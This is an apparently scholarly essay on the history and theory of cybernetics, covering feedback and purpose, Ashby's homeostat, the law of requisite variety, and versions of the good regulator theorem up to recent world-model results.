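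The work changed how Wiener thought about people. To test the method in the laboratory, Bigelow had built an apparatus in which a person tried to make one spot of light follow another across a wall. The controls were deliberately confusing, so the operator kept making errors, and a circuit tuned on earlier runs could predict them to a significant degree. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison recounts that officials who saw the predictor found it uncanny, as if it anticipated a person's intentions. Galison argues that Wiener came to regard both the enemy pilot and his own side's gunner as servomechanisms, which are machines that correct their own errors. Wiener put it more mildly in *Cybernetics*, writing that he and Bigelow had concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary activity. Pickering, in *The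 Birth of Cybernetics*, likewise traces the 1943 essay to this unsuccessful project.

### Clocks, torpedoes and cats

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change in an object in relation to its surroundings. They proposed to study only what goes into the object and what comes out, leaving aside what it is made of and how its parts are arranged. This let them treat machines and animals alike, but almost everything was behaviour under their definition, so they divided the subject by a series of questions.

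"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour as passive or active according to where its energy comes from. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive because its energy comes from the thrower. A soaring bird's flight is also passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. A running cat's behaviour is active because the cat supplies its own energy.

They then divided active behaviour according to whether an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move toward a final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it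 at random. But they called the purpose of a target-seeking torpedo intrinsic.

Next they asked whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on. In the torpedo they do, and Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. When a snake strikes at a frog, the movement is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The strike has a purpose but no feedback. (An anti-aircraft shell is in the same position as the snake's head, since nobody can correct it in flight, and this is why the gunners needed a prediction.)

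Some creatures and machines that use feedback respond to where the goal is, and others to where it will be. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards the place that the mouse is about to reach, which requires predicting one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. An animal's senses can also limit its ability to predict. A bloodhound on a trail cannot predict, because scent gives it information about distance but none about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage, but they had no experiment to support this.

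"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to rule out the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, where it puts the snake's strike. Nahas reconciles the two statements by supposing that purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal to start it, while teleological behaviour needs signals throughout. This works for the snake, which saw the frog before it struck. It doesn't work for the paper's other example, a machine set to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light. Whoever aimed the machine saw the lamp, but no signal from the lamp ever reaches the machine itself.

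The phrase "may be interpreted" is a bigger problem, because the essay does not specify who does the interpreting. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague but defended it with the example of a person lifting a glass of water. The person chooses to drink, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order, and the movement follows automatically. The purpose of a voluntary act, they concluded, is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". They argued that physiology had failed to explain voluntary movement because it neglected this fact. When experimenters stimulate the motor area of the brain, they trigger the outgoing nerve pathways but not a purpose.

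This is hard to reconcile with their method. They had promised to look only at inputs and outputs, but their evidence for the physiological fact was our awareness of acting voluntarily, which Watson would have rejected. That evidence also can't show that a torpedo has a purpose. They conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "operationally largely meaningless" and kept the concept because it was useful. Feedback is much easier to identify, since an observer can move the target and see whether the torpedo turns.

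They did not quite claim to have explained purpose, either. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, credits them with replacing a cause in the future by present causes that act in a circle. But their essay describes purpose as independent of causality altogether, and Nahas points out that the snake's strike counts as purposeful even though it involves no circle. Nahas thinks they most likely assigned causes to the study of an object's inner workings and purpose to the study of its outward behaviour. If so, they had said which behaviour is purposeful but left others to find its causes.

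### When the correction comes late

Some of their best evidence came from feedback that fails. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course, and at each step the controller makes a correction of *k* times the error, so that

next error = error − *k* × error.

Engineers call *k* the gain. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. A gain of 1.2 overshoots slightly, taking the error from 10 to −2 and then to 0.4, but the error still shrinks toward zero, as it does for any gain between 0 and 2.

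Now suppose that the controller sees each error one step late:

next error = error − *k* × previous error.

The table compares the two cases and adds a late controller with a much weaker gain. In both late columns, the error was already 10 in the step before the start.

| Step | Prompt, gain 1.2 | One step late, gain 1.2 | One step late, gain 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 7.5 |
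| 2 | 0.4 | −14 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |

At step 1 the ship is 2 degrees off on the other side, but the controller is still reading the old error of 10 degrees, so it pushes the ship another 12 degrees in the same direction. That would have been right for the old error, but it makes the present one worse. Rosenblueth and colleagues were describing this effect when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies.

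One can find the limit by looking for a solution in which the error is multiplied by the same number *z* at every step. The second equation then becomes *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. If *k* is above a quarter, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error oscillates, and its swings change by a factor of √*k* per step. They shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When *k* is exactly 1, which was the perfect gain without the delay, the ship keeps swinging between 10 degrees on one side and 10 on the other. With a gain of a quarter, the ship never overshoots, but it is still about one degree off after five steps. Wiener had met the same compromise between accuracy and stability in his predictor.

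In this simple case, a controller can allow for the delay by storing its last correction and subtracting it from the late reading. The result is the present error, as long as nothing else has moved the ship in the meantime. If wind or waves were also moving the ship, the controller would have to predict their effects too.

By Wiener's later account, he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was a nervous disease in which people swing more and more widely as they try to complete a movement. Rosenblueth recognised this as cerebellar tremor, which Wiener later compared to the swings of a bad thermostat. Patients may show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they try to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further as it gets closer, and the water spills. The three men proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

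It is impressive that engineers could describe a disease before they had heard of it. But the resemblance couldn't show whether the patient's trouble was a delay, an excessive gain or something else, because, as the essay itself argued, things with very different insides can behave alike. The patient is also a useful case for the definition of purpose, since nobody watching would doubt that the patient is trying to drink, even though the final condition never comes about.

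### Taylor's objections

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published Richard Taylor's attack on the essay, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, noted in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that on the essay's definition even a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He thought the definition of purpose was just as loose. Najafi and Galison discuss three of his counterexamples. A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Somebody fixes a lead weight to the rim of a roulette wheel, which then stops at certain numbers more often. Each object reaches a final condition that stands in a definite relation to something else, so each seems to qualify as purposeful under the essay's definition.

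Taylor also doubted that anyone can identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that steers towards propeller noise might hit a decoy, a noisemaker towed behind the ship. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, the torpedo has reached its goal, the source of the noise. The navy that fired it would say that it missed, but one has to know what the designers wanted to agree.

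Taylor also objected that people pursue things that do not exist. Perry had made much the same point with the example of someone hunting for a pin that isn't there. This is a more serious problem for the 1943 essay than for most theories of purpose, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had made purpose depend on signals from the goal, and a goal that doesn't exist cannot send any.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also described a car chasing a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver was a person or a mechanism with suitable sense organs and controls. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes this question.

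On an open road, a car following a man might move the same way whether a human or a mechanism is steering, since either turns when the man turns. But suppose the man went home an hour ago. A human driver who believes the man is still on the road will drive up and down it looking for him. A mechanism that steers by signals from the man receives none, so it has no error to correct. An engineer could add a search routine, but then something in the car has to represent the man while he is away, and the behaviour no longer depends on signals from the goal.

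The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld made this repair explicit in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). A feedback device is controlled by the relation between the signal it receives and a *reference value* inside it, such as a thermostat's set point. A set point can exist even if the room never reaches it, and the person hunting for the pin can likewise have an idea of a pin when there isn't one. I think this answers the objection about missing goals. But it requires looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had ruled out at the start. It also leaves unexplained what makes an inner state an idea *of* a pin.

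Rosenblueth and Wiener had more trouble with Taylor's example of a magnetic compass, whose needle returns to north whenever something disturbs it. Under their 1943 classification they could have dismissed the example, because only active behaviour counted as purposeful and the needle has no energy of its own. In 1950, however, they granted that it seemed desirable to regard the needle's movements as purposeful, and they accepted the weighted roulette wheel as well. As Nahas notes, they revised their classification to make room for passive purposeful behaviour.

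Von Glasersfeld considers the compass a particularly misleading example, because the magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. In a room at 18 °C, a thermostat lights the furnace if it is set to 20 and leaves it off if it is set to 16, but a compass has no setting to change. Still, someone who studies only the needle's movements will see a deviation that shrinks after every nudge, roughly as the first equation above would predict. Once Rosenblueth and Wiener had counted the needle as purposeful, they had little reason to exclude a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. They could still exclude the brick, because it doesn't follow the passer-by who steps aside.

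In the rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose by the agent's beliefs and desires, including beliefs the agent never notices. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. This account easily explains the case of the missing pin, since the person hunting for it believes it is there. But it also brings back the inner states the behaviourists had tried to avoid, and it does not help anyone build a purposeful machine. Taylor added that Perry's 1917 discussion of self-regulating machines had already covered a virtually identical theory.

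### Who sets the dial

A reference value still has to come from somewhere. Von Glasersfeld borrows a distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask between the purpose *for* a device and the purpose *in* it. Somebody who is tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter. The purpose for the lighter exists before the lighter does, and once somebody has built it, the same purpose is in it. With a guided missile, as with the householder's thermostat, the user always sets the goal. (W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, from the late 1940s, could rearrange its own connections to regain stability, but Ashby had fixed the limits it kept to.)

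Living things have no user to set their reference values, so von Glasersfeld suggests that they make their own out of past experience. A prisoner planning an escape remembers which actions led to which results, picks some of those results as steps on the way out, and compares the present situation with each of them in turn. This is a reasonable account of the intermediate goals, but it doesn't explain why the prisoner wants to be free. Nahas finds a related complaint in the philosophers Hans Jonas, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon: cybernetics left out the agent who has the goal and benefits from reaching it. A torpedo, for example, doesn't benefit from hitting a ship. *The Things We Do* also faults early cybernetics for not explaining where a purpose comes from, and notes that "purpose" hardly appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* except in "purpose tremor", the name of the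 patients' condition.

The 1943 essay also deals with one goal at a time. Suppose the mouse runs past a sleeping dog. The cat is now too far from the mouse and too near the dog, and correcting one error makes the other worse. The cat could add the two corrections together, but the result depends on their weights, which set how much closer to the dog it is worth going to get a foot closer to the mouse. Measuring the two distances more accurately won't supply those weights, because they depend on how much the cat wants the mouse and how much it fears the dog.

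Wiener needed a rate of exchange of this kind for his predictor, to compare a few large misses with many small ones, and he used squared distance because he could do the mathematics with it. A gunner who cares only about hits would instead give a burst within 40 yards a utility of 1 and any other burst a utility of 0. The expected utility of a shot is then its chance of hitting. On the second Camp Davis flight, Wiener's predictor seemed to have a slightly smaller mean-square error than the straight-line prediction, but it scored five fewer hits.

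## How a system can keep itself stable without being told how

A thermostat corrects errors only if somebody has connected it the right way round. If an electrician swaps two wires, the furnace burns whenever the room is too warm and stays off whenever it is too cold, so every error grows. Animals have no engineer to connect them correctly, yet they keep many variables steady and learn to control some of them during their own lives. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that found working connections by trial and error.

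### Essential variables

Ashby started from the work of the physiologist Walter Cannon, who in 1932 described how the body keeps vital variables within limits despite disturbances. Cannon called this homeostasis. Asaro gives blood pressure, blood sugar and body temperature as examples of such variables. The body may need different mechanisms at the two limits, such as sweating when it is too hot and shivering when it is too cold. Ashby called the vital variables *essential variables*, because the system survives only if they stay within limits.

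In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain learned behaviour rather than inborn reflexes, which natural selection can explain. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw or stalk it, but later it sits just close enough to keep warm. Someone using a microscope for the first time has to learn to push the slide further right to bring an object on the right of the view to the centre. Students learn this in a few days, though nobody can be born with the right connection because it reverses the usual relation between hand and eye. Ashby asked what kind of mechanism could change its own behaviour, and why the change would usually be for the better. The explanation can't rely on neurons recognising an improvement, because nothing that happens to a neuron corresponds to a fire or a microscope.

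Ashby's answer was a system with two feedback loops. The first runs between the animal and its surroundings. The second acts only when an essential variable reaches a critical value. It then changes the connections in the first loop at random, and keeps changing them until the essential variables stay within their critical values. The connections then stay as they are. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. In an animal, the critical values must lie some way inside the limits of survival, or the changes would start too late.

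### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

Ashby built the homeostat to test this reasoning, and presented it at the Macy meeting of 1952. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swung like a needle. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its needle's distance from the centre, and these currents turned their needles. One component set the direction of each incoming current and another set its strength. With some settings the needles moved to the centre and returned there after a push, but with others the slightest push sent them further and further out.

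Ashby could choose the settings by hand, but he also gave each unit a rotating switch with 25 positions, whose settings he took from a published table of random numbers. Together, the four switches offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's needle swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved to the next position every two or three seconds until the needle came back.

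In one trial, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection while it was running. The needle moved away from its resting position, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth brought the needle back. In another trial, he joined two needles with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he hadn't thought of until the machine was finished. The needles became unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine settled into a new arrangement. When Ashby removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new arrangement depended on it.

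### The autopilot with its wires crossed

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. The autopilot is a servomechanism with a fixed correction rule, like the ship's controller described earlier. With a gain of 0.5, each correction halves the roll. If a mechanic connects the controls in reverse, the gain becomes −0.5, and successive corrections increase a roll of 4 degrees to 6, then 9, 13.5, 20, 30 and 46. An ordinary autopilot would keep making the same wrong correction until the plane crashed.

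An ultrastable autopilot with a limit of 45 degrees would make the same mistake six times and then draw a new gain at random. Suppose it draws −0.2. The roll grows to 55 degrees, past the limit, so it draws again. If it now draws 0.8, the roll falls to 11 degrees and then to 2, and the search ends. A gain of 1.8 would also have ended the search, although the plane would then rock from side to side, with each swing 80% as large as the one before. The homeostat cannot rank the arrangements that pass its test, whereas Wiener's mean-square error could rank any two predictors.

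This crude test saves the designer a lot of work. Ashby calculated that stabilising a linear system of a thousand variables takes at least a thousand correct adjustments, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one has to specify only about six things. One of the six is where the critical values lie, and they can be in the wrong place. Ashby mentions an otherwise healthy seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. When she was one, she dislocated and broke her elbow without complaint, and more than once her mother smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. Injury didn't change her behaviour, because no signal reached a critical value.

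The method also fails when danger arrives all at once. If one position of the needles released a spring that wrecked the machine, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid it, because it changes its behaviour only after things have begun to go wrong. Ashby pointed out that animals have the same weakness, and that trapping and a cat's stalking both rely on it.

### Waiting for a lucky combination

He was more worried about time. Suppose a random arrangement has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and finding a stable one takes a second on average. If an animal needs a single arrangement that is stable in two environments, each trial has a one in a hundred chance of success, and for *N* environments the chance is one in 10ᴺ. At that rate, the search would take about a minute and a half for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

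More variables cause the same trouble. Ashby thought a homeostat with a hundred units would have practically no chance of finding a stable arrangement, and the brain has billions of cells. The homeostat also can't build on partial success. It goes from complete failure to complete success in one step, while a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. And when the homeostat adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first, whereas a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two.

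These problems mostly arise because every part of the machine affects every other part. If twenty separate parts each have one chance in ten of being right at each trial, getting all twenty right at once takes about 10²⁰ trials, but it takes only about 200 if each part can keep its own solution once it has found one. Ashby found an example of parts learning separately in the sea anemone. An experimenter fed one side of an anemone's mouth with pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it until it was trained too.

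The parts of a brain can't all be separate, though, because many tasks require them to work together. A learner driver who can barely keep the car straight veers toward the pavement whenever they change gear. They have to learn to steer and change gear without one disturbing the other, while still using both to drive. Ashby's remedy was a system whose parts are connected at some times and independent at others, and he spent the rest of his book on how such systems adapt. Such a system can adapt quickly if the problem divides into nearly independent pieces, but random search can't find such pieces if the problem has none.

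### Six disturbances and two responses

A regulator may also have too few responses to succeed, however long it searches. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety. Suppose a knob has six positions, numbered 0 to 5 around a circle. Someone sets it to one of the six, and a regulator can then leave it alone or give it half a turn. The table shows where the knob ends up.

| Knob set to | Leave it | Half a turn |
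|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

No response gives the same result for two of the six disturbances, so no number appears twice in a column. With two columns, each final position can therefore result from at most two disturbances, which leaves at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 final positions. The regulator can achieve this minimum by leaving the knob alone at 0, 1 and 2 and turning it at 3, 4 and 5. It would need six responses to bring the knob to 0 every time.

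If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby put it as "only variety can destroy variety". A thermostat can cope with countless disturbances using only two responses, partly because many disturbances need the same correction. An open window, a cold night and a draught under the door all cool the room, and lighting the furnace corrects all three. The thermostat also acts repeatedly, and ten successive choices between on and off give 1,024 possible sequences.

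Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, apply the law to the utility functions that an AI system might maximise. People's moral judgments vary with emotion, culture and who did what to whom. A utility function that leaves these out gives the same value to cases that people judge differently, and an attacker can look for such cases. This is a sound argument for including more information, but enough variety only makes good regulation possible, since a regulator that can make all six turns of the knob could still bring it to the wrong position every time.

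### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, tried to show in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that a regulator also needs a model of whatever it regulates. They hoped the result would give engineers a reason to build models and become the foundation of a "theoretical neurology", because the brain acts as a regulator to keep its owner alive.

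Conant and Ashby had a low opinion of regulation by error, the thermostat's method, because an error has to occur before anything can correct it. A cow's brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if someone puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the body reacts before the cold causes an error. Conant and Ashby thought higher animals increasingly regulate in this way.

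Their theorem concerns a system in state *s*, a regulator that makes a response *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. The probabilities of the states are fixed. A regulator is optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

The entropy of the outcomes is zero bits if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The good regulator theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping" *h* from *S* to *R*, so the system's state *s* determines the regulator's response, *r* = *h*(*s*).

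The knob example, now with all six turns available, illustrates the proof. Suppose a regulator that finds the knob at 1 sometimes turns it to 0 and sometimes to 3, and that across all cases 0 and 3 each come up half the time, which gives an entropy of one bit. If the regulator chooses 0 a little more often when the knob is at 1, so that the totals become 60% and 40%, the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes two outcomes in the same state can't be optimal.

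An optimal regulator may still mix responses that have the same outcome. One step back and five steps forward both bring the knob from 1 to 0, and a regulator could choose between them at random. Conant and Ashby called this unnecessarily complex. If the regulator always makes the same one of the two turns instead, the entropy doesn't change and the response becomes a function of the state.

The proof shows only that, which is a much weaker claim than the title. Suppose a spring always returns the knob to 0, and turning the knob only interferes. The best regulator then does nothing in all six states. "Do nothing" is a function of the state, so this regulator counts as a model of the knob. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, where they point out that the function may be constant, and that taking the same action in every state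 is no evidence of a model.

The proof also describes the regulator by the probability of each response given the true state, which assumes that the regulator has perfect information about that state. The regulator never has to infer the state from partial evidence, which is the usual reason for building a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. They also warned that one could prove practically anything about models by adjusting the definition of "model".

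Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a thermostat that reliably holds a house at a uselessly high temperature still counts as good. The original paper began with a set of good outcomes, but the theorem doesn't use it.

The 1970 theorem has an objective function, entropy, which is to be minimised, but it falls outside expected utility theory because no utility function over outcomes can replace entropy. A house that is always at 20 °C and a house that is always at 5 °C both have zero entropy, so they are equally good by this standard. A coin toss between the two has an entropy of one bit, so it is worse than either. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, under which a mixture of two equally good prospects must be exactly as good as each of them.

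Later writers have often treated the paper's title as its result. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, report that under the theorem a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. Aliman and Kester conclude from the theorem that an AI system's utility function must be a model of human moral intuitions. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support their conclusion, because it describes how the best regulator responds once somebody has chosen the standard of success, and a utility function is such a standard.

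### When forgetting is costly

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth published a repair, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He wrote that the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". His first change was to replace low entropy with high expected utility. His second was to give the regulator an observation instead of the state itself. The best it can then do depends on the probabilities of the states in the light of that observation, which statisticians call the posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves *as if* it first worked out the probabilities and then decided, though it may do nothing of the kind inside. (Wentworth wasn't sure that this held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for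 regulators that minimise entropy with imperfect knowledge.)

To show that something inside the regulator must be a model, Wentworth added a delay. Suppose you read a detailed weather report in the morning but can keep only a short note to use when you make a decision that evening. If you know the decision will be whether to take an umbrella, you need only write "umbrella" or "no umbrella". But suppose you could be offered any bet on rain, at any odds. If one morning's report makes rain 60% likely and another's makes it 70% likely, there is a bet you should take only if the chance is above 65%. The same note can't serve for both mornings, so it has to record the probability of rain. If it also has to be as short as possible, it should record nothing else.

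Wentworth's result covers any regulator that meets four conditions. It maximises expected utility. It receives information in at least two stages. It stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally. Finally, the later information can present enough different decision problems that any two different posteriors call for different decisions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the posterior, differing at most in how it is encoded. This is a model in a much more ordinary sense than the one in the 1970 paper, but the conditions are strict, and a real brain or neural network makes mistakes and stores things it never needs.

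### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, present a theorem that needs neither utilities nor optimality. An observer picks a *good set* of states for the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it.

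A simple thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the furnace is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and the good set is 19 to 21 °C. The furnace comes on at 19, goes off at 21, and at 20 stays on or off as it was.

| Furnace | Room now | Room next | Furnace next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
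| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

These four states lead only to one another, so the thermostat is a good regulator. The room is always at 19 or 20 when the furnace is on, so an observer may say that a thermostat in the "on" state *believes* that the room is at 19 or 20. In the "off" state it believes that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues require these beliefs to change as a careful reasoner's would. A reasoner who believed "19 or 20" while the furnace was burning would expect 20 or 21 next, and after a reading of 21 would conclude that the room was at 21. At that reading the thermostat switches to "off", where it believes only "20 or 21". This belief is less precise than the reasoner's but still true, and the definition allows forgetting.

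Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that are consistent with its environment and that always place it inside the good set. The converse also holds. But the beliefs and the goal belong partly to the observer. The beliefs can be trivial, like those of a doorstop, which has only one state and so a "belief" about the door that never changes, or they can change with every clue, like a detective's. This is how the theorem can apply to every regulator, including simple robots that seem to have no model, and why calling something a good regulator reveals very little about what is inside it. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to chance events is not obvious.

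### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ruled out the doorstop by requiring that an agent reach many goals, including goals with several steps, nearly as often as the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can recover the probabilities that govern its environment.

Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and a robot has experience with the button. A researcher gives it the compound goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Before it starts, the robot must turn left or right to show which of the two it is aiming for. If *k* is 3, "more than 3" is clearly the better choice, and if *k* is 9, "at most 9" is. The chance of at most 6 openings is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so the best choice changes when *k* reaches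 7, and dividing 7 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the button opens the door.

Ramsey measured a person's belief in rain from their choices between bets, but such beliefs can be false. The robot has to succeed in the real environment, so we can infer from its choices how the door behaves. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem for this reason. One may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, but that doesn't mean the agent has learned anything about the world.

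If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, then the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For the door, with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

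The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, where every state can be reached from every other and the agent sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped the assumption that the agent sees everything and allowed agents that act partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Multi-step goals remain essential, because Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its actions.

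Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a narrow sense, to mean a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for everything from learned simulators to programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to fill in the table, but not that the agent consults such a table when it acts.

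Both Wentworth and Richens et al. use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to address Ashby's question of what a controller needs to succeed. Wentworth assumes expected utility outright. Richens et al. measure an agent by its chance of reaching a goal, which is an expected utility in the same way as the gunner's chance of a hit. They require only that the agent succeed often enough, not that its preferences satisfy any axioms. In both cases the agent needs a model because it has to be ready for many different tasks. A thermostat has only one task, so neither result requires it to contain a model of the house.

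## What the founders knew of each other's work, 1943–1953

Wentworth combined a utility function with Ashby's regulator in 2021, but the people best placed to try this in the 1940s knew each other well. The two accounts began separately. Von Neumann proved his main theorem about two-player games in 1928, more than ten years before Wiener worked on gun predictors, and Wiener and Bigelow came to feedback through engineering, not economics. But the two groups met often from 1945 onwards, so ignorance of each other's work can't explain why the accounts stayed separate after that.

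### Princeton and New York

In December 1944 Wiener invited a handful of physiologists, statisticians and computer designers to a meeting in Princeton, on behalf of himself, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who had designed a computer at Harvard. The meeting took place on 6 and 7 January 1945, according to Wiener's letters, although he later dated it to the late winter of 1943–44. Von Neumann spoke about computing machines and Wiener about communication engineering. The next day, the neurophysiologists Warren McCulloch and Rafael Lorente de Nó described the brain. The group then split into four working parties, on prediction, statistics, differential equations and neurology. None covered games or economics, although *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* had come out the year before.

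Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, quotes McCulloch's memory of one discussion. The physiologists had to imagine two sealed boxes captured from the Germans. One had exploded when opened, and they had to work out how to learn what the other did. Wiener, who had been snoring, got up and said they should feed it random noise and record the output. McCulloch thought noise would fail because an input has to match something the machine can respond to. He recalled that von Neumann saw this in his face, then argued it out with Wiener until the two went off to lunch arm in arm.

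Wiener was delighted with the meeting. According to Lily Kay, in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, he planned a "Teleological Society", a journal and a research centre, and hoped for money from the Guggenheim and Rockefeller foundations. He also tried to bring von Neumann to MIT, which offered him a professorship in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, while Wiener was so distressed by its use that he drafted a letter of resignation from MIT in October. Von Neumann stayed at Princeton, and nobody founded the society.

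Wiener and von Neumann met again at the conferences that the Macy Foundation, a medical charity, held in New York from March 1946, which McCulloch chaired. The core group included Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, who had written the 1943 essay together. Von Neumann was also a member, as was Savage, who would later derive utility and probability together from preferences. Bigelow also went to Princeton in 1946 to build von Neumann's computer. Wiener names Morgenstern as the group's adviser on economics, but the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences doesn't list Morgenstern among the members, and says that no representative of economics came to any of the ten.

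The first five conferences published no proceedings, so it is harder to establish what von Neumann said there about games. He gave the opening talk at the first, on digital computers. He and Wiener both claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, and that September the foundation held a separate meeting for social scientists to hear them explain how. The American Society for Cybernetics lists no talk by him on the theory of games, so one can safely say only that he recommended the theory.

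The group did come across a case that should have interested him. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch recalled that the psychiatrists wanted a common measure of human desires, like the one economists "believe they have". McCulloch answered with a net of six neurons he had first described in 1945. The neurons form three feedback loops, each driving one action, with links that let one loop suppress another. Suppose loop A suppresses B, B suppresses C, and C suppresses A. An animal with this net can always choose between two actions, but it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits those choices, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

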